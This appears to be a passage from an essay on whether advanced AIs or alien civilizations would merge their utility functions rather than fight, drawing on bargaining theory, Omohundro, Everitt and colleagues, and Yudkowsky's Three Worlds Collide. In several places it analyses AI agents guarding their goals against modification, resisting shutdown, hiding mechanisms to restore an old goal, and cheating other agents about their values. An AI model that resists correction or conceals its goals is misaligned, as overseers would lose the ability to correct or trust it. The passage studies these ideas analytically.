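Merging can also weaken a party's position in later negotiations. Suppose A, B and C are equally strong, and a three-way pact would save 30 units. Under Nash's bargaining solution, each gets 10. If A and B merge first, their successor bargains as one party and gets 15, or 7.5 for each of its two goals. Unless the merger made them stronger in a war, they would have done better to wait.

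C may not wait for the merger to finish, because it would have a 57 percent chance of beating A alone and a 44 percent chance of beating the successor. If C expects the successor to attack, it would do best to strike before A and B have combined their forces, which could take tens of millions of years if they are in different galaxies. A and B could offer C a place in the merger, or C could look for a partner of its own, which would turn four civilizations into two large blocs. C would be in the most danger if it lay between A and B. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* finds that where fast expansion is practical, a species that can see two expanding civilizations is likely to be trapped, and would reach a boundary with them whichever way it expanded.

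Bystanders might instead protect C. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that any interstellar attack is a dangerous gamble. If civilizations are so close that the victim has no time to develop defenses, civilizations must be common, so many others will probably see the attack and may treat the attacker as a threat.

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, calculates how much such unseen observers matter. A civilization that wants to survive as long as possible has found a neighbor, and it can strike, collaborate or do neither. In one example, the neighbor is a known aggressor. If nobody else is nearby, striking gives the civilization 2.63 expected steps of survival out of 3, compared with 1.91 for doing neither. But an unseen third party might destroy the aggressor anyway, then punish a civilization that had struck first and help one that had not. Dam shows that striking is guaranteed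 to be better only if the chance that some unseen party acts is at most 44.5 percent. Over 200 later steps, the limit falls to about 4 percent.

If the civilization knows nothing about the outsiders, the limit is below one half for every option, including collaboration. Fear of unknown powers is therefore not a reliable reason to merge, since a merger could provoke an outsider as easily as deter one. In the special case where the civilization knows its neighbor completely and assumes that no outsider would help it, the limit for collaboration can approach 100 percent, while the other two options stay below one half.

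Dai expected a society of AIs to keep merging until one remained, but each merger would carry its own risk of betrayal. If each of ten mergers had a 5 percent chance of ending in disaster, the chance of completing all ten safely would be about 60 percent. For an AI with 60 units, a 5 percent risk of losing everything is an average loss of 3 units, so a merger that saved only 1 or 2 units on guards and haggling would not be worth it.

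Dai's prediction is most plausible on a single planet, where the AIs can inspect each other quickly, attack without delay, and trade constantly. Between galaxies, merging saves less and verification takes millions of years, so Wiblin's patchwork of separate owners is more likely. Mergers might then stop at one agent per galaxy or group of galaxies. Once the expansion of space prevents two powers from exchanging signals, they can't negotiate a merger.

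## Would a merger be the end of the original values?

Suppose A and B merge, and their successor turns 60 units into paperclips and 40 into thumbtacks, as agreed. This serves A's goal better than a war would have. But A no longer exists, and the successor will never put paperclips above everything else.

Researchers usually expect an AI to resist this kind of change. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all rational AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. If A considers becoming a thumbtack maximizer, it still values paperclips, so it judges the change by how many paperclips would result, and a thumbtack maximizer would make none. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot built to win at chess, which would resist being made to care about checkers as well because it would then play less chess.

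### Why an agent would rewrite its own goal

By the same reasoning, A should merge. It expects 48 units of paperclips from war if it keeps its goal, but gets 60 if it merges. A paperclip maximizer prefers 60, so A's original goal gives it a reason to replace that goal.

Omohundro's 2013 essay allows for this. A system that has lost a war would rather accept a new goal that keeps part of the old one than be completely destroyed, and a system that has run out of money might agree to promote an advertiser's products. The chess robot resists being unplugged only because it can't win games while unplugged. A has no similar reason to resist being shut down if its successor will make more paperclips than A could.

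A does have to trust the successor. Omohundro points out that a system with many copies will still usually want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's. If A feared that the successor might make no paperclips, it would merge only when more than 80 percent sure that the successor would keep the agreement, since 80 percent of 60 is 48.

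A can't get the same benefit by keeping its goal and behaving as the merged agent would, because B responds to what A wants as well as to what A does. Haggstrom (2020), writing with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, examines cases where an AI would change its own goal for this reason in *An AGI modifying its utility function in violation of the strong orthogonality thesis*. An AI gains by changing its utility function only if it expects the change to serve the old one better. This usually requires that the AI cares how others will treat it, and that they can at least partly observe what it wants. An AI that has no rivals, or whose goal nobody can read, has no such reason to change.

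*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a formal version of the argument that agents protect their goals. In its model, an agent chooses at each step both an outward action and the utility function its next self will have. The agent adds up the utility it expects at all later steps, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. The agent's choices depend on how its designers told it to calculate this sum.

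A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. It can get the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), by adopting a function that gives everything the maximum score. An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its present function but doesn't foresee that changing itself would change how it acts. It is therefore indifferent to rewriting itself, and might do so by accident. A "realistic" agent uses its present function and foresees the effects of the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent modifies itself, it will still act as well, by its original utility function, as it would have without the change.

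This doesn't rule out a merger, even though a successor that makes thumbtacks is not acting as a paperclip maximizer would. The proof assumes that what the agent observes next can't depend on which utility function it has chosen. A value handshake violates that assumption, because B hands over its resources if A adopts the shared goal and attacks if A doesn't. A can still be a realistic agent that foresees both responses, compares how many paperclips each would lead to, and chooses the merger.

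Once the successor exists, it will protect the merged goal for the same reason that A protected its own. If A had hidden a mechanism to restore the pure paperclip goal later, the successor would want to find and remove it.

But the successor will also judge any later change by the merged goal, which can end badly for A. Miller, Yampolskiy and Haggstrom describe a third AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips. Suppose the successor values both products equally and expects a war with this newcomer to leave it with 40 units of each. The newcomer offers peace if the successor adopts its goal, which would produce 120 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. The successor accepts because 120 is more than 80. A's original goal ends up with nothing, even though both agents had good reason to accept the agreements they made.

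A could guard against this by insisting that the successor reject any later change that is worse by A's original goal, and B would presumably want the same for thumbtacks. The successor would then have to refuse the newcomer's offer and fight. This condition also makes the successor harder for others to trust, because either original goal could still override a new agreement, even though the successor no longer pursues the two goals separately.

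### What it means for a value to survive

Whether A's goal has survived depends on what "survive" means. A value can survive in the outcome, when the world contains more of the valued thing than it otherwise would. It can survive in an agent, when somebody still wants that thing for its own sake. And it can survive undiluted, when some agent pursues it and gives no weight to anything else.

A value can survive in one of these ways without the others. If a woman leaves her money to a library, the bank that manages the fund may keep buying books for a century even if nobody at the bank cares about reading. Her value survives in the outcome but not in the bank. A copy of A locked in a box with no resources would be the opposite case, because it would want paperclips as purely as A did but would never make any.

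The arrangements that A might agree to differ in all three respects:

| Arrangement | Units of paperclips | Does an agent still want paperclips? | Does an agent want only paperclips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border at 60-40 | 60 | Yes, A | Yes, on A's side |
| Merger with a fixed 60-40 mix | 60 | Yes, the successor | No |
| Lottery for the whole goal, A wins | 100 | Yes, the successor | Yes |
| Lottery for the whole goal, A loses | 0 | No | No |

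With linear utility, A is indifferent between the border, the fixed mix and a lottery it has a 60 percent chance of winning, even though its goal would vanish completely if it lost. A paperclip maximizer wants paperclips to exist, and it cares whether anyone continues to want them only to the extent that this affects how many there are.

But most people would probably be disturbed by a future that contained everything they had hoped for and nobody who cared about it. This is partly because a value with no defender is easy to drop when circumstances change. Many people also value the caring itself. Somebody who wants friendship to survive wants there to be friends, not just a machine that arranges the behavior of friends according to a contract. Such values can survive in the outcome only if some agent still holds them.

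### After ten mergers

Alexander's story stops after one handshake, but a successor that keeps expanding might meet other agents. Suppose A starts with 100 units of resources and merges with an equal, then the successor merges with an agent of its own size, and so on. After ten mergers, A's goal gets 1/1024 of the final successor's resources. But that successor has 1,024 times as many resources as A did, so it still puts 100 units into paperclips.

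Fighting would be much worse. If each war destroyed a fifth of the combined resources and each side had an even chance of winning, A would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all ten wars. It would then hold about 11,000 units, so its average outcome would be about 11 units.

If the goals are linear, a weight of 1/1024 without a guaranteed share could mean no paperclips at all. To keep its 100 units, A would need each agreement to guarantee its share, and each new partner would have to accept all the shares promised before.

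Dilution is also more serious for goals about proportions. The AI in Dai's early example, which wanted at least 60 percent of the accessible universe to be paperclips, would fail after a single merger with an equal. A religion that wants everyone to share its faith would have the same problem. Goals about amounts do much better. Goals that are easy to satisfy may even gain, because a tiny weight in the merged goals, applied over an enormous region, can still secure every improvement that takes almost nothing from the other parties.

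A long series of mergers favors the values the parties share. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), an alien species called the Superhappies is eager to combine its values with those of everyone it meets. A reader commenting on one chapter, *Three Worlds Decide*, asked what would happen if the Superhappies kept meeting species that all changed them in the same direction. Suppose each of the 1,023 other civilizations in A's series gave a tenth of its weight to preserving forests. The final successor would give nearly a tenth of its weight to forests and less than a thousandth to paperclips. Widely shared values would outweigh those peculiar to one civilization, even though no civilization had put the shared values first.

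### Values that resist being weighed

A weighted sum assumes that enough of one thing can make up for the loss of another, but no benefit can make up for breaking an absolute prohibition. Suppose A were instead a civilization that forbids cruelty whatever the benefit, and that some cruel process would raise B's output. If the successor gave cruelty a finite penalty, it would use the process whenever the benefit was large enough. If the penalty were infinite, the successor would have to avoid even the smallest chance of cruelty and could spend all of B's share on precautions, so B would refuse to merge on those terms.

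The parties could instead write a rule into the agreement that forbids the successor from deliberately using the process, and let it weigh everything else. If this lowered B's share from 42 units to 38, B would still do better than the 32 units that war is worth to it. Most prohibitions could probably be included this way and still leave both sides better off than in a war. The exceptions are prohibitions on what the other side most wants, and pairs of prohibitions that can't both be obeyed.

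Some values depend on who pursues them. A people may want to govern itself and make its own discoveries, which a successor can't do for it. Suppose such a people takes B's place and counts each unit that the successor manages for it as half a unit. A share of 42 would then be worth only 21, less than the 32 it expects from war. A border would give it the full 42. The successor could get the same result by leaving this people a region to run for itself, but the merger would then have changed very little in that region.

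Yudkowsky's story is about human values of both kinds. A human starship meets two alien species at once. The Babyeaters eat their own conscious children and consider this the foundation of morality. The Superhappies have abolished pain and are far more powerful than the other two species. They propose to "combine and compromise the utility functions of the three species" (quoted in All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*) and to compensate everyone for the changes. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before the young became conscious. Humans would lose the capacity for pain and embarrassment, and would adopt a harmless version of the Babyeaters' custom. The Superhappies would take up art and humor.

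In one ending, humanity accepts. In the other, part of the crew seizes the ship and blows up a star to close the only known route to Earth. Fifteen billion people live in the star's system, and most of them can't be evacuated in time. The crew judges those deaths better than a future in which nobody is human in the present sense.

This can be a consistent choice. If the crew values the altered future at close to nothing, the offer lies outside the bargaining range, and an agent that protects its goals should refuse it. But according to All The Tropes, a large group of readers, also judging by human values, found acceptance the more compelling ending. Their disagreement suggests that people don't know how much weight they give to pain, struggle and staying as they are. A human negotiator would have to quantify those weights before agreeing to anything.

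Other readers objected to the terms, not to merging itself. One commenter on *Three Worlds Decide* thought the deal absurdly one-sided, since alien art and jokes were worth almost nothing to humans. Another suggested switching pain off by default and letting adults turn it back on. That would satisfy the Superhappies' main concern, that children suffer without having consented, and humans would give up much less. The offer in the story also comes from a species that intends to change the Babyeaters whether they agree or not, so the crew is closer to a defeated party than an equal.

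Civilizations that refuse to change their values can still compromise on what they do. *Babyeater's dilemma* describes ten civilizations whose values are fixed for good. Each has one planet and cares about distant planets as much as its own. Each can follow its own favorite policy, which is worth 10 by its own standards and 1 by everyone else's, or a compromise policy that is worth 3 to all. If each follows its favorite policy, the ten planets together are worth 10 + 9 × 1 = 19 by each civilization's standards. If all ten adopt the compromise, the total is 10 × 3 = 30. Every civilization does better and keeps its original values, even though no planet follows any civilization's favorite policy.

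Some compromises may be wrong even when both sides gain. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the philosopher Avishai Margalit defends most compromises for the sake of peace, including unjust ones, but not "rotten" ones, which establish or maintain an inhuman regime based on cruelty and humiliation. By this standard, a treaty that guaranteed the Babyeaters' border and left them alone might be worse than the Superhappies' merger, which would at least end the killing of conscious children. A merger would be rotten if the successor had to set aside some worlds for cruelty because a partner valued it. An agent that cares only about outcomes might still accept if those worlds would have been just as cruel without a deal. Margalit's view gives a reason to refuse even then, because an agent that agreed to the merger would share responsibility for the cruelty.

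### Would competition leave everyone with the same values?

In the deals described so far, each party gives up only as much of its goal as the deal requires. Haggstrom and his co-authors also consider a darker possibility, in which competition makes AIs give up nearly all of their goals and end up with almost the same utility function.

They imagine many AIs with the same technology competing for resources they need to survive. Each devotes a fraction p of its utility function to being an attractive ally or a dangerous enemy, and the rest to its original goal. If a higher p always brings more resources, and falling slightly behind means death, competition drives p toward 1. Miller illustrates this to his students with a starving city. A villain offers to free 70 percent of the inhabitants from the need to eat, choosing those who have mutilated themselves the most. Competition for the places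 pushes nearly everyone either to mutilate themselves almost to death or to give up and starve.

The conclusion also assumes that the AIs don't coordinate to limit the competition. A value handshake is a form of coordination, and AIs able to merge could presumably agree on a maximum p as well. They might cheat, for example by showing one neighbor a change that the others couldn't see. The condition that a small disadvantage is fatal is also less likely to hold for civilizations millions of light-years apart, especially if defense is easier than attack. Competition doesn't have to produce a single winner, either. If aggressive AIs do well against passive ones but ruin each other, a mixture of the two types can be stable. And an AI that began as a paperclip maximizer might still make an enormous number of paperclips, even if it kept only a small weight on making them.

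Competition could also push parties to simplify their values so that they can merge, as Dai feared in his 2025 exchange with Ngo. Suppose A has complicated values that B can't verify, and can merge only by submitting a simpler version. If merging would give A a share of 58 units and war would be worth 48 to it, A gains by simplifying if the simpler version captures more than about 83 percent of what it cares about. If A could also get 58 from an ordinary border, it has no reason to simplify. The pressure is strongest when others have already merged into a bloc that could overrun anyone left outside.

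Ngo compared such a merger to the royal marriages that united Spain, which treated each royal family's interests as its country's. He expected something similar if a small council ended up deciding how advanced AI is used. A dictatorship could join if its dictator got a seat, while a democracy would be torn over giving its current leader so much power. Both the marriages and the council make merging easier by leaving out most people's values.

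Ngo still saw reasons for optimism. The universe is large enough to leave plenty of room for deals that benefit everyone. Few of the agents alive at any time want simpler goals, so most share an interest in limiting this kind of competition. Powerful agents might also keep devoting some resources to the values of their weaker ancestors, hoping that their own successors will do the same for them. Ngo called this a generational contract, though a superintelligence that expected never to be replaced would have little reason to honor it.

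Another participant in the exchange thought the size of the universe doesn't help anyone whose utility is linear in resources, but gave a different reason to doubt that goals need simplifying. An instruction to keep humans alive and return their resources later is short, and it covers everything humans want without listing it. Complicated goals would also add little to the resources needed to launch space probes. This seems the best answer to Dai, provided that nobody manipulates the humans in the meantime.

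The AI researcher Beren Millidge took a more hopeful view of competition in a talk at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, arguing that it doesn't have to destroy variety. The oceans contain a great many competing species of plankton, partly because when one becomes common, the others face pressure to evolve against it. Human kindness and fairness also came out of fierce competition, since groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't, so a society of AIs might develop similar values. Because no mind has a reason to join a merger that ignores what it cares about, the merged mind's values should be some combination of its members' values. Millidge suggested that the most successful values might resemble liberalism, which lets people disagree about most things and still work together.

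Millidge listed conditions under which agents come to value cooperation itself, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings and limited ability to calculate. Superintelligences might not meet the last condition. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out in each case whether stealing would benefit them. An AI that could work this out would still cooperate when it was useful, but might not value cooperation for its own sake.

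Several people who replied to the talk were unconvinced. One argued that evolution could have met the same needs with social instincts as different from human ones as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another accepted that machines might have their own versions of trust and affection, but saw no reason why these should extend to humans. Corporations already have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only corporations would be dead. So cooperation and the familiar words for it might survive every merger, while the things people wanted from cooperation disappeared.

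### When a civilization with fixed values meets another

A singleton might try to lock in its values long before it meets another civilization. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI would make this possible. Digital error correction could preserve a detailed statement of values almost perfectly, and AI-run institutions could pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Hanson and colleagues estimate that humanity's descendants could meet another expanding civilization within 2 billion years. Values locked in for a trillion years would therefore have to survive contact with a civilization that had locked in different ones.

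What happens at that point depends on what the singleton has fixed. If it has fixed only its goal, it can still merge whenever a merger serves that goal. But its founders may also have forbidden it ever to hand over control, to protect against traitors. It could then agree to a border but not to a merger. If the founders had forbidden all concessions, it would have to fight, and in A's position it would get 48 units instead of 58.

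The founders could allow an exception for contact with an equal, but someone inside might exploit it, perhaps by faking one. If A put the chance of ever meeting B at one half, the exception would be worth 5 units on average. If A held 60 units, a 10 percent risk of losing them all to such a trick would mean an average loss of 6 units, so A would do better without the exception.

Even without a merger, the founders' values might not survive expansion over long distances. Millidge notes that a mind can't think faster than signals cross it. A mind that filled a sphere several light-minutes across around a star might have one thought every few minutes, and one that stretched to the nearest other star would need years for each thought. A singleton that wants to spread farther has to send out descendants that think for themselves, and it can't correct them if their values drift. If it expected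 too much drift, it would have no reason to send them. B would therefore meet a distant descendant of A at the border, and would merge its goals with whatever that descendant had come to want.

The terms of a merger would also be hard to change. The successor would protect the merged goal, so shares based on the balance of strength at the time of the merger could last as long as the successor did. This is especially dangerous for a civilization that is still working out what it values, as humanity is. Such a civilization could ask for a clause that devotes its share to whatever its people conclude they value after further thought. B could accept this if the agreement fixed the size of the share in advance and ruled out the one conclusion B would have to fear, that the thumbtacks should be eliminated.
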